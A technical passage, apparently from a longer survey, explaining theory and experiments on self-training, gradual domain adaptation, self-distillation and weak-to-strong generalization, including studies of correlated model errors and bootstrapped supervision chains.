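Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, analyse self-training step by step in a simple setting with two round clouds of points, one for each class, centred on opposite sides of the origin. A classifier is a direction, and it labels a point positive if the point lies on that direction's side of the origin. The best direction points at the centre of the positive cloud. At each step, the current classifier labels fresh points and takes a small training step on those labels. Frei and colleagues prove that this turns the classifier towards the best direction, provided its starting error is below a fixed constant. Self-training needs roughly d/ε² unlabelled points to come within ε of the best possible error, where d is the number of dimensions.

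The proof needs a more accurate starting classifier than "weak" suggests. If the clouds are standard Gaussians, the formula puts the constant below 0.2 per cent, so the starting classifier must already be right on more than 99.8 per cent of points. The clouds must also be far enough apart for a classifier to reach that accuracy. The constant comes from the method of proof, though, and self-training can succeed from a much less accurate start.

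Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, derive an exact formula for a simpler procedure on two Gaussian clouds. The classifier labels the points, flips the sign of those it labels negative, and takes the average of all the points as its new direction. If the clouds overlap so much that even the best classifier has an error of 9.1 per cent, then according to the formula, self-training with unlimited unlabelled data reduces an initial error of 25 per cent to about 12 per cent after one round and 9.4 per cent after two.

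This works for much the same reason as co-training. The classifier labels a point using only its position along the classifier's current direction. Given the true class, a Gaussian point's position in any perpendicular direction is independent of its position along the current one, so the perpendicular directions act as a second view in which the labelling errors are random. Averaging over the points cancels these errors and shows which way to turn the classifier's direction. With too little data the errors don't cancel, and in the same example with 400 dimensions, a round with fewer than about 155 unlabelled points would make the classifier worse.

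Frei and colleagues point out that for Gaussian clouds, clustering methods can find the two classes without any labels, but can't determine which label belongs to which class. As in Blum and Mitchell's theorem, most of the information is in the unlabelled data, and the teacher is needed mainly to match the labels to the classes.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the keyword rule mislabels all sarcastic reviews, which account for 20 points of its 30 per cent error, and the other 10 points are random errors on the rest. Suppose also that sarcastic reviews attract recognisably sarcastic comments. The random errors still cancel, but every sarcastic comment thread has the wrong label, so the best-fitting comments model learns to predict the wrong label for those threads. It reaches 80 per cent accuracy, compared with the rule's 70, but however much data it is trained on, it keeps every error that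 depends on a feature detectable in both the reviews and the comments, such as sarcasm.

Language models appear to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 349 models in its largest comparison, reports that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this pattern, since two accurate models would both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

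Forecasting questions avoid that problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 such questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier work, so the comparison is rough. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. Correlated errors could explain the vote's lower score, but so could a majority of weaker models outvoting the best one.

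These comparisons do not involve one model training another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested that case directly. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance. Their measure is

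similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is zero for independent models and one for perfect agreement. It uses the models' full probabilities, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues then repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks, using supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, students of 7 to 9 billion, and the confidence term from Burns and colleagues. Students improved less on tasks where they had been more similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation arises because a student that starts far behind its supervisor differs more from it and has more to gain. Controlling for the initial accuracy gap reduced the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12 per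 cent of the remaining variation.

They also found that students learned some things from their supervisors that they did not learn from true labels. They compared each student with a copy of the same model finetuned on true labels. Where the copy was right and the supervisor wrong, the student was right 71.9 per cent of the time, so it had corrected many of the supervisor's errors. Where the copy was wrong and the supervisor right, the student was still right 42.2 per cent of the time. The supervisor's labels must have helped there, which is only possible if the two models have different weaknesses.

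Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that, among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, models will be able to correct fewer of each other's errors. But the study compared existing models on multiple-choice questions, so it could not show that similarity itself reduces the gain. Showing that would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues consider how to do this an open problem.

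## Gradual self-training on slowly changing data

The proofs about co-training and self-training assume the data stay the same from one round to the next. In practice, data often drift. Sensors age, roads change, and the neural signals that a brain-machine interface reads can shift within a day. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, asked what self-training can do when only the earliest data are labeled and the model has to work on the latest.

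One test case is a collection of American high-school portraits, which a network must classify as male or female. Only the earliest 2,000 photographs, from 1905 to 1935, have labels. The next 14,000, up to 1969, have none, and the target photographs are the 2,000 after those, up to 1973. A network trained on the labelled photographs correctly classifies about 98 per cent of other photographs from the same years, but only 75 per cent of the target photographs. If it labels the target photographs itself and retrains on those labels, its accuracy on them rises only to 77 per cent.

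Gradual self-training instead works through the unlabelled photographs in order of date. The model labels the next 2,000, discards the 10 per cent it is least confident about and retrains on the rest. It repeats this with each following 2,000 until it reaches the target years. This raised accuracy on photographs from those years to 84 per cent.

### Why small steps can succeed where a jump fails

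Kumar and colleagues give a small example in which a direct jump fails completely. We can restate it using film reviews with two features, one for words such as "superb", whose meaning stays fixed, and one for a slang word whose meaning gradually reverses.

| Stage | Positive reviews (fixed words, slang) | Negative reviews (fixed words, slang) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Intermediate data | 1, 1/3 | −1, −1/3 |
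| Target data | 1, −1/3 | −1, 1/3 |

Either feature is enough to classify the labelled reviews, so suppose the model uses only the slang. It then gets every target review wrong, and retraining on those labels teaches it the reverse of the correct labels. It still labels every intermediate review correctly, but its scores there are only a third as large as on the labelled reviews. Retraining on the intermediate reviews favours scores of at least 1 in the right direction, and a cap on the size of the weights prevents the model from reaching them by tripling its old scores. It therefore has to give weight to the fixed words. Any classifier within this cap that scores at least 1 in the right direction on every intermediate review also classifies every target review correctly.

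Their theorem makes this argument general for linear classifiers. If R is the cap on the length of the weight vector, an example with a score of at least 1 lies at least 1/R from the boundary between the classes. This distance is called the margin. If no example moves further than ρ between stages, and ρ is less than 1/R, then every example that was correct by the full margin stays on the right side. Kumar and colleagues measure mistakes with the ramp loss, which is 0 for such an example, 1 for any example on the wrong side, and in between for an example that is correct by less. If the share of positive examples also stays constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

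loss after a step ≤ [2/(1 − ρR)] × loss before it + α\* + [4BR + √(2 log(2/δ))]/√n

Here α\* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier can reach on the new data, B limits the typical size of the inputs, and n is the number of unlabelled examples at each stage.

The old model's error rate on the new data is at most its old loss divided by 1 − ρR. The factor in the bound on the student's loss is twice as large, 2/(1 − ρR), because wrong pseudo-labels can both raise the measured loss of the best classifier and lower that of a student that has learned them. If examples move half the margin at each step, ρR is 1/2 and the factor is 4. Even with unlimited data and perfectly separable classes, an initial loss of 1 per cent then gives bounds of 4, 16 and 64 per cent after one, two and three steps.

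Errors can grow exponentially. Suppose reviews lie on a line with the model's boundary at zero, and 1 per cent of all reviews are positive ones that lie just on the negative side, so the model labels them negative. A batch of positive reviews half that size drifts towards the boundary and then across it. Moving the boundary would give the approaching batch more room but would fit the negative labels on the first group worse, and that group is larger, so the boundary stays where it is. Once the batch has crossed, it also gets negative labels and helps to keep the boundary in place when a batch twice as large approaches. The error reaches 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5 per cent after two, four and six steps and continues up to 50 per cent, although a single fixed classifier would have been right throughout.

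Without drift, the loss grows much more slowly. Kumar and colleagues prove that after T rounds of self-training on unchanging data, the loss is at most T + 1 times its original value. *Context Collapse* (2026) similarly proves that expected error grows linearly when each model trains on fresh output from its predecessor, but stays bounded if the training set keeps the data from every round.

Stronger assumptions about the data can prevent the errors from accumulating. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a pair of Gaussian clouds like those Frei and colleagues analysed. Given unlimited unlabelled data, a classifier that starts close to the best direction recovers the best direction at every step if the clouds move slowly enough compared with the distance between them. However, Kumar and colleagues assume, but do not show, that each round of self-training finds the best nearby classifier.

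### The experiments

Kumar and colleagues compared gradual self-training with three alternatives, averaging results over five runs. For the digits, they rotated MNIST images by up to 5 degrees in the labelled data, by 55 to 60 degrees in the target data, and by angles in between in the intermediate data. Each image appeared at only one angle, so the model could not use rotated copies of the same image to link one angle to the next.

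| Accuracy on the target (per cent) | Gaussian clouds | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data, pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The pooled version is the most informative comparison because it used the same unlabelled examples. It did 50 points worse on the digits, so most of the gain there came from taking the images in order. On the portraits it did only five points worse. When Kumar and colleagues lengthened the portrait sequence to 20,000 intermediate photographs and chose a later target, gradual self-training reached only 60.6 per cent, against 56.5 per cent for self-training on the target directly.

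Individual examples also have to change in small steps, as the theorem suggests. In another version of the digit experiment, each stage mixed nearly upright images with images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, and the share of rotated images rose by a twentieth each time. The overall mixture changed slowly, but each image that changed did so by about 55 degrees at once. Gradual self-training reached 33.5 per cent, about the same as the direct jump.

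### What makes the model change

A model's own labels already match its predictions, so something other than the labels has to force those predictions to change. In the slang example, the cap on the weights did this. Without the cap, the model could triple its weight on the slang, reach a loss of zero on the intermediate reviews and keep making the same predictions. It would then get every target review wrong. Such restrictions, called regularization, usually matter less as the data grow, but here a model without them may never change its predictions, however much unlabelled data it has.

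Hard labels, which record only the predicted class, are important for a similar reason. If the model gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive and then trains to match that 0.7, the best it can do is predict 0.7 again. Hinton and colleagues wanted a student that copied its teacher's probabilities, but in gradual self-training a perfect copy has not adapted to the new data. A hard label changes the target from 0.7 to 1, so the model has to become more confident, and it may have to use other features to do so.

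Kumar and colleagues tested both points with neural networks, using dropout (switching off random units during training) and batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network) as regularization. On the digits, gradual self-training reached 83.8 per cent accuracy with regularization and hard labels, 45.8 per cent without regularization and 44.1 per cent with probabilities as labels. On the portraits, the corresponding accuracies were 82.6, 76.5 and 80.1 per cent.

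A further experiment tested whether more data would make up for the lack of regularization. With 2,000 digit images, rotated three degrees at a time, the regularized network reached 93.1 per cent accuracy and the unregularized one 55.7. With 20,000 images they reached 87.4 and 55.1, so most of the gap remained. This result agrees with the theory, though 20,000 images is well short of unlimited data.

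### How many steps to take

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly in the number of steps T:

target error ≤ source error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Δ is the average distance between the data at consecutive stages, so TΔ is the length of the whole path. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. The bound is linear because each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it. If a classifier's scores change smoothly with its input, its error can rise only in proportion to how far the data move. A student that fits its teacher's labels also behaves almost exactly like the teacher on that stage's data, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n.

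This is consistent with the example in which the error kept doubling, because Kumar and colleagues measure the furthest that any example moves, while the distance in the newer bound can be an average over all examples. In the doubling example, no review moves far in one step, but the number of reviews that move keeps doubling, so the average distance doubles too and TΔ grows exponentially.

The new bound also does not show that gradual self-training is better than leaving the original model unchanged. By the same argument, the unchanged model's error can rise only in proportion to the direct distance from source to target, which is never longer than the path. The evidence for small steps therefore comes from Kumar and colleagues' theorem and from the experiments.

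The theorem also shows why there can be a best number of steps. Suppose the data move three margins in total, in equal steps, with unlimited data and perfectly separable classes. With three steps, each step is as long as the margin and the guarantee disappears. With four steps, the bound grows by a factor of 8 per step, reaching 8⁴ = 4,096 times the original loss. With five steps it reaches 5⁵ = 3,125 times, and with six, 4⁶ = 4,096 times. These bounds are far too large to be useful, but they show the trade-off between longer steps, which put more of the pseudo-labels at risk, and more steps, which give errors more chances to multiply.

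Wang and colleagues derive the best number of steps differently. If the source and target are L apart and each step may cover at most a distance Δ_max, their formula amounts to L/Δ_max, apart from constants and logarithms. This is the fewest steps that can cover the distance, which is best because every extra step adds sampling error. The formula takes Δ_max, the largest safe step, as given, so anyone using the method still has to find it by experiment.

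They tested this on shifted and rotated digits, forest data and portraits. On all four data sets, the error first fell and then rose as they increased the number of steps. A longer path also raises the bound, so they suggest that anyone who can construct the intermediate data should keep close to the shortest route between source and target.

*Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) describes several later methods that generate artificial intermediate stages when the observed ones are sparse. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), accuracy on every data set rose with the number of intermediate stages and then levelled off. With this method, stages added beyond that point brought little benefit but did no clear harm.

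### Small steps in model size

Burns and colleagues also replaced one large step with several small ones, but their steps were increases in model size. This idea, known as bootstrapping, had long been discussed in AI safety as a plan for people to align a system only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to align a more capable one, and so on. In the experiment, the smallest model labelled chess puzzles to train a somewhat larger model, which then labelled puzzles for a still larger one. There were two intermediate model sizes between the smallest model and the final student.

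Burns and colleagues chose chess because PGR there had been much lower when the supervisor was far smaller than the student. Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. The students' accuracy had levelled off as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a larger gap had not lowered PGR in those settings.

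That explanation may not be enough, because small steps could help even if PGR did not depend on the gap. Suppose a supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, three increasingly large models have ceilings of 65, 70 and 75 per cent, and every student recovers a tenth of the gap between its supervisor and its own ceiling. The largest model would reach 61.5 per cent directly and 62.8 per cent through the chain, for a PGR of 0.10 and 0.19 respectively. A difference of 1.3 points is easy to miss in a preliminary experiment. It is also possible that later steps recover a smaller share of the gap, because the errors that remain after one student has learned from the labels are the hardest for the next student to correct.

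Later results with chains of models are mixed. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that an intermediate model improved the final student's generalization. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini reduced the accuracy loss caused by the weak model's answers, but the final model still lost too much accuracy.

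*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports no benefit from the eight chains it tested. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to them. The first teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters that reinforcement learning had made an expert at the task. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 77.7 per cent when it learned directly from this teacher and at most 76.8 per cent at the end of a chain. Chains also did worse than direct training for students with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The differences are only a point or two, and the chess work used a different training method, but these findings suggest that the chess result does not hold for weak-to-strong training in general.

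We can't use the theory of gradual self-training to determine when such chains will work, because it deals with changes in the data. It fits the portrait experiment, where the photographs changed and the network's architecture stayed the same. In the chess experiment, the network grew while the puzzles came from the same collection throughout. The data shift is therefore zero, however many models the labels pass through, and for that case Kumar and colleagues prove only a limit on how fast the error can grow.

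The aims also differ, since gradual self-training is meant to preserve a model's accuracy, whereas bootstrapping has to improve it along the way. None of these bounds ever falls below the starting error. The gain in bootstrapping presumably comes from what each larger model learned in pretraining, which neither theory includes. Neither theory has a counterpart to the margin for model size that would let developers determine how much larger the next student can safely be.

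## Proofs about why self-distillation can improve on the teacher

In gradual self-training, the model could learn from new data as the data changed. In self-distillation, the student trains on its teacher's predictions for the same examples, yet it often becomes more accurate than the teacher. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) describes this as a mystery, because the procedure gets no new information about the task.

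Researchers have suggested that repeated training strengthens regularization, that the teacher averages away label errors, that its probabilities are better targets than single labels, and that the student combines the teacher's features with its own. These explanations are compatible, but they rest on different assumptions, and some apply much better than others to a student that is stronger than its teacher.

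### Repeated fitting as stronger regularization

Mobahi and colleagues study a model that fits labelled points with the smoothest function whose average squared error on the labels is within a set tolerance. That function's predictions then become the labels for the next round. Each round smooths the previous round's predictions a little more, unless the tolerance is zero, in which case the student reproduces its teacher exactly.

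We can split the labels into patterns, or directions, some of which are easier for a smooth function to express. One fit keeps a share d/(d + c) of each direction, where d is higher for easier directions and c is the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, works the same way. If c is 1 and three directions have d equal to 9, 1 and 1/9, the first fit keeps 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of them. Each later fit keeps the same shares of what the previous fit kept, so after three fits 0.729, 0.125 and 0.001 remain.

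Repeated fitting removes much more of the weaker directions than a single fit with a larger penalty does, for the same loss in the strongest direction. To reduce the strongest direction to 0.729 in one fit, c would have to be about 3.3, which would leave 0.23 of the middle direction and 0.03 of the weakest.

This helps if the weak directions contain mostly noise. Suppose the true signal lies entirely in the strongest direction and has a squared size of 1, and label noise adds a variance of 0.2 in every direction. The expected squared error is then the square of the lost signal plus the variance of the remaining noise.

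| Number of fits | Error from lost signal | Error from surviving noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.214 | 0.224 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.183 |
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.070 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 0.424 | 0.024 | 0.449 |

The second fit helps because it removes more noise than signal. By the third, most of the noise in the two weaker directions is gone, and further fits mainly shrink the signal. The model then underfits, meaning it is too simple to express what the labels contain.

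This example keeps the penalty fixed, but Mobahi and colleagues' model fixes the tolerance and changes the penalty each round. The labels shrink until the zero function fits them within the tolerance, and the solution collapses to that function. Mobahi and colleagues guarantee that the collapse comes only after a certain number of useful rounds, during which the ratio of strong to weak directions grows at least exponentially.

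They also show that a single fit with a suitably altered definition of smoothness would produce the same function as several rounds. This largely explains how extra rounds can help without adding information, since they can do so by changing which functions the fit favors. The theorem does not show whether that change suits the task.

The theory applies to neural networks only in the limit of very large width, but Mobahi and colleagues found the predicted pattern in ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round of self-distillation, while test accuracy rose at first and later declined. Stopping training early at the same training loss gave different test accuracy from self-distillation.

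### Averaging away label errors

In the ridge example, the student improved only because the labels were noisy. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analyse this case for a student that learns from a mixture of the teacher's prediction and the original label:

target = ξ × teacher's prediction + (1 − ξ) × original label

Das and Sanghavi prove that a higher ξ reduces the error caused by label noise but increases the loss of signal. They also find that the best ξ can be above 1 when the labels are very noisy, although practitioners normally keep it between 0 and 1. In the ridge example, the best ξ for the second fit is about 1.43, which lowers the error from 0.180 to 0.176. If the teacher predicts 0.6 for an example whose label is 1, the student's target is then about 0.43, which is further from the label than the teacher's prediction.

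A fairer comparison is with a single fit whose penalty we have also tuned. With the best penalty, the single fit in the example has an error of 0.186, so much of the apparent gain from self-distillation came from a poor initial penalty. Das and Sanghavi show that well-tuned self-distillation still does better than the single fit when more of the signal lies in the stronger directions. They also prove that in some problems it brings no improvement.

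*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) extends this to many rounds, each with its own ξ. If the data have r directions of different strengths, r rounds with the right settings reach the lowest error possible with any number of rounds, which is 0.167 in the example. With the best settings, a longer chain of rounds is never worse than a shorter one, because setting the first ξ to 0 makes the first student identical to the teacher, and the remaining rounds can repeat the shorter chain. Mobahi and colleagues' later rounds do harm because they no longer use the original labels.

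Pareek and colleagues construct problems in which the best single fit has almost r times the error of r tuned rounds of self-distillation. They also prove an advantage over one round, but the constant in that bound is so small that the bound guarantees no improvement unless r exceeds about 500. The advantage over a single fit disappears if all the directions are equally strong or if the signal is spread equally among them.

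Their results on real regression data varied accordingly. On an air-quality data set, two tuned rounds of self-distillation reduced the squared error from 2.01 to 1.06, while one round barely helped. On a data set of household appliance energy use, self-distillation did not help. Tuning also requires a separate set of labelled examples to compare settings.

For classification, Das and Sanghavi prove that a student can correct every one of its teacher's mistakes. In a simplified example, 400 of 1,000 positive reviews are mislabelled as negative. The teacher estimates the probability that a review is positive by giving 40 per cent weight to the review's own label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and 60 per cent to the average label of similar reviews, which is 0.6. It therefore gives 0.76 to the correctly labelled reviews and 0.36 to the others, so it repeats every wrong label. A student that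 applies the same weights to the teacher's probabilities gives 0.664 and 0.504. Both are above 0.5, so the student classifies every review correctly.

With fewer than about 17 per cent wrong labels, this teacher would classify every review correctly, and with much more than 40 per cent, the student would fail too. Das and Sanghavi's theorem gives a similar range. In one of their settings, if between 37.5 and 46.1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the student classifies every example correctly, while the teacher is right only on the examples that were labelled correctly. However, they assume that all training examples of the same class are equally similar, and that examples of different classes have nothing in common. They also treat the training set as the whole population, so the teacher's mistakes are wrong labels it has memorised.

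Their experiments support the idea that the gain depends on noise. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained image network, with students trained on the teacher's probabilities alone. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 classes, the student did no better than the teacher when the labels were clean, but was 8.5 points more accurate when half the labels were wrong. With ξ at 1.5, the gain rose to 10 points.

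Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, tried to separate the benefit of removing label noise from the benefit of the extra information in the teacher's probabilities. They analysed linear classifiers on two overlapping Gaussian clouds. Without label noise, one round of self-distillation lowered the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. With noise, hard labels worked almost as well as probabilities, so most of the benefit came from the teacher's predicted classes. The benefit was greatest for medium-sized data sets, because with too little data the teacher cannot correct the labels, and with plenty of data there is little left to improve. The analysis uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but simulations agreed with the results.

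### Noise removal and forgetting

In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) derive the best time to stop self-training in linear regression with more features than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns only from its predecessor's predictions on new inputs. Each model has the smallest weights of all those that fit its training labels exactly.

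When there are more features than examples, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that affects predictions on the new inputs. With twice as many features as examples, this removes half the remaining noise variance on average. A signal survives much better if it lies in a direction along which the data vary a lot, because the student can learn it from almost any sample of inputs. With at least as many examples as features, the student would copy the teacher exactly.

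In their simplest case, the data have variance s along the one direction that carries the signal and variance 1 along all others. Let r² be the squared size of the true weights, σ² the variance of the label noise, and τ the ratio of features to examples, minus one. After t rounds, test risk (the expected squared error on new inputs) is the sum of two parts:

forgetting(t) = r²s × [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²

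noise(t) = noise(t − 1)/(1 + τ) + τr² × s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

The noise part starts at σ²/τ + τsr²/(s + τ)². In later rounds, its second term is the new sampling error that each set of inputs introduces. The table gives the values of these formulas for τ = 1 and s = 19, with label noise as large as the signal. Errors are scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

| Rounds after the first fit | Forgetting | Noise | Test risk |
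|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The risk follows a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point after five rounds. Each round roughly halves the noise but removes only 5 per cent of the model's remaining signal. With endless rounds, the signal also shrinks to zero and the risk returns to 1. If the data varied equally in every direction, signal and noise would shrink at the same rate and the curve would not be U-shaped.

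Wu and colleagues also show how to estimate the best stopping time from the original noisy labels, without a separate test set. The estimate is reliable because the noise in their model is random and has no pattern. If the labels were systematically wrong, a model would score better by reproducing the errors.

The theorems also assume Gaussian features and no new noise after the first round. But Wu and colleagues found a U-shaped error curve when they trained a deep network on CIFAR-10 with moderate label noise. With heavier noise, the error kept falling for longer. This suggests that the trade-off isn't limited to linear models, although the formulas can't predict when to stop for a deep network.

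### Better targets than single labels

Even correct labels are noisy in one sense. If 60 per cent of lukewarm reviews are positive, each one's label is a random draw that doesn't show how close the case was. According to *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024), Menon and colleagues observed in 2021 that replacing labels with the true class probabilities makes the training loss less variable.

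Take a student that gives these reviews a 0.7 probability of being positive. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.36 on a positive label and 1.20 on a negative one, with an average of 0.70. If the target is the probability 0.6 instead, the loss is 0.70 on every such review. The average is the same, but it no longer depends on which labels happened to be in the sample. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) gives a version of Menon and colleagues' bound that shows why this matters:

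true loss ≤ average training loss + O(√(V log(M/δ)/n) + log(M/δ)/n)

V is the variance of the losses on the n training examples, M measures how varied the student's possible rules are, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A lower V makes the training loss a better estimate of the true loss, so the student is less likely to learn a rule that fits only the sample.

The true probabilities are unknown, so the teacher can only estimate them. A teacher that gives every lukewarm review 0.99 classifies them the same way as one that gives 0.6, but its probabilities are much worse targets. This may explain why a more accurate teacher sometimes produces a worse student. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* also points out that Menon and colleagues did not show why minimising this less variable loss should improve the student's accuracy.

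In self-distillation, the teacher sees the same labels as the student, one per example, so its better estimates have to come from comparing examples. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, note that a model can learn from near-duplicates with different labels how uncertain each of them is. They interpret the teacher's prediction as a prior belief about each example, which the student combines with the label. Ordinary label smoothing softens every label by the same amount, whether a review is enthusiastic or lukewarm.

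Zhang and Sabuncu repeated self-distillation for ten generations on CIFAR-100. Accuracy generally rose, as did the variation in the teachers' confidence from one example to another. Raising the temperature of a single teacher's probabilities produced a better student than ten generations of self-distillation had. The students stopped improving at about the temperature where the variation in confidence levelled off, even though the teacher's average uncertainty kept rising. This agrees with their interpretation but is only a correlation. It also fits poorly with Takanami and colleagues' finding that probabilities added little in a linear model.

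### Combining different features

Allen-Zhu and Li proposed an explanation that does not depend on noise or ambiguity. As Pareek and colleagues summarise it, different networks learn different views of the same data, an ensemble combines those views, and self-distillation combines them implicitly.

For example, most positive reviews might praise both the acting and the plot, so either cue is enough to classify nearly all the training reviews. Suppose the teacher learns the acting cue by chance. A student with different random starting weights might have learned the plot cue from the original labels. But the teacher's probabilities vary with how strongly a review praises the acting, so the student has to learn the acting cue to match them. If it also learns the plot cue, it can classify new reviews that praise only the acting or only the plot.

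This could explain gains on clean data, which theories of noise removal struggle to explain. It may also be why Das and Sanghavi saw no gain with clean labels, since their teacher and student used the same fixed features and so had no different features to combine. But it works only if the data contain several useful cues and the two networks tend to learn different ones.

### When the student is stronger than the teacher

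Distillation can remove noise only if the teacher learned from noisy labels and the student cannot memorise its targets. Burns and colleagues' weak supervisors learned from true labels, and their mistakes came from their own limitations. The proofs about averaging therefore apply here only if those mistakes look random to the student, as the errors on long reviews did to a student with no information about length. Wu and colleagues compare their result to weak-to-strong generalization, but their model assumes noise with no preferred direction, and a weak model's mistakes probably have one.

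Regularization also requires a limited student, but it can help even when the labels contain no random noise. Its effect depends on how easily the student can represent the pattern of the teacher's errors. If one fit keeps only 10% of that pattern, training removes most of the errors. If it keeps 90%, further rounds will erase correct answers about as quickly as errors. A stronger student can probably represent more of the correct patterns easily, but it may also represent more of the teacher's errors easily.

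Better probability targets can help even when no labels are wrong, as long as some examples are ambiguous and the student has limited data. This explanation compares a student trained on probabilities with the same student trained on single labels. In self-distillation, the model trained on single labels is the teacher, so a student that beats ordinary training also beats its teacher. When the supervisor is small and the student is large, beating ordinary training and beating the supervisor are different comparisons. Good probabilities from the supervisor would make the student's training more reliable, but that is no reason to expect the student to outperform the supervisor.

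Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation best fits a student that is stronger than its teacher. It requires only that the student have useful features the teacher lacks, and a large pretrained model is likely to have many. It does not require noisy labels or a limit on the student's capacity. Goel and colleagues found that students corrected many of their supervisors' errors and also learned things from their supervisors that true labels had not taught, which is consistent with students combining their own features with their teachers'. But in the film example, both cues led to the correct answer. When a weak supervisor's label is wrong, the student's own features conflict with that label, and we can't predict from this explanation which the student will follow.

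## Experiments with students as large as their teachers, or larger

In 2018, Furlanello and colleagues measured an effect that most theories of self-distillation later set out to explain. They trained an image classifier on true labels, then trained a second network with the same architecture, but different random starting weights, to match the first network's probabilities. They called students trained this way born-again networks. They tested mainly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and most of their networks were DenseNets, in which each layer passes its output to all later layers in its block.

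| Test error on CIFAR-100 (per cent) | Teacher | Student | Second student, different start | Student that also learned from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.61 | 17.68 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.62 | 16.93 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.26 | 16.50 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.13 | 16.41 |

Every student outperformed its teacher, and students did better when trained without the true labels than with them. The smallest network's first student performed almost as well as the largest teacher, which has about eight times as many parameters. That was partly luck, since a second student of the same teacher improved on it by only half as much. Later generations, each taught by the one before, brought small and inconsistent gains.

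The results on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, were weaker. Five of eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse. The largest improvement, from 3.81 to 3.50 per cent error, amounts to 31 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images.

Hinton and colleagues had suggested that a student learns from the probabilities its teacher gives to the wrong classes, because these show which classes resemble each other. Furlanello and colleagues tested this with two controls. In one, they kept the teacher's highest probability and shuffled the rest, so for a photograph of a maple, "bus" might get the probability the teacher gave to "oak". In the other, the student learned only from true labels, but examples counted for more when the teacher was confident about them.

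Averaged over the four DenseNets, the ordinary students improved on their teachers by 0.99 points, the students with shuffled probabilities by 0.38 and those with weighted examples by 0.11. (Furlanello and colleagues write that weighting helped three of the four networks, but in their table it helped two, left one unchanged and harmed the fourth.) These are mostly single runs, so the exact sizes of these gains mean little. Still, resemblances between classes seem to account for some, but not all, of the ordinary students' gain.

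### A weaker teacher for a stronger student

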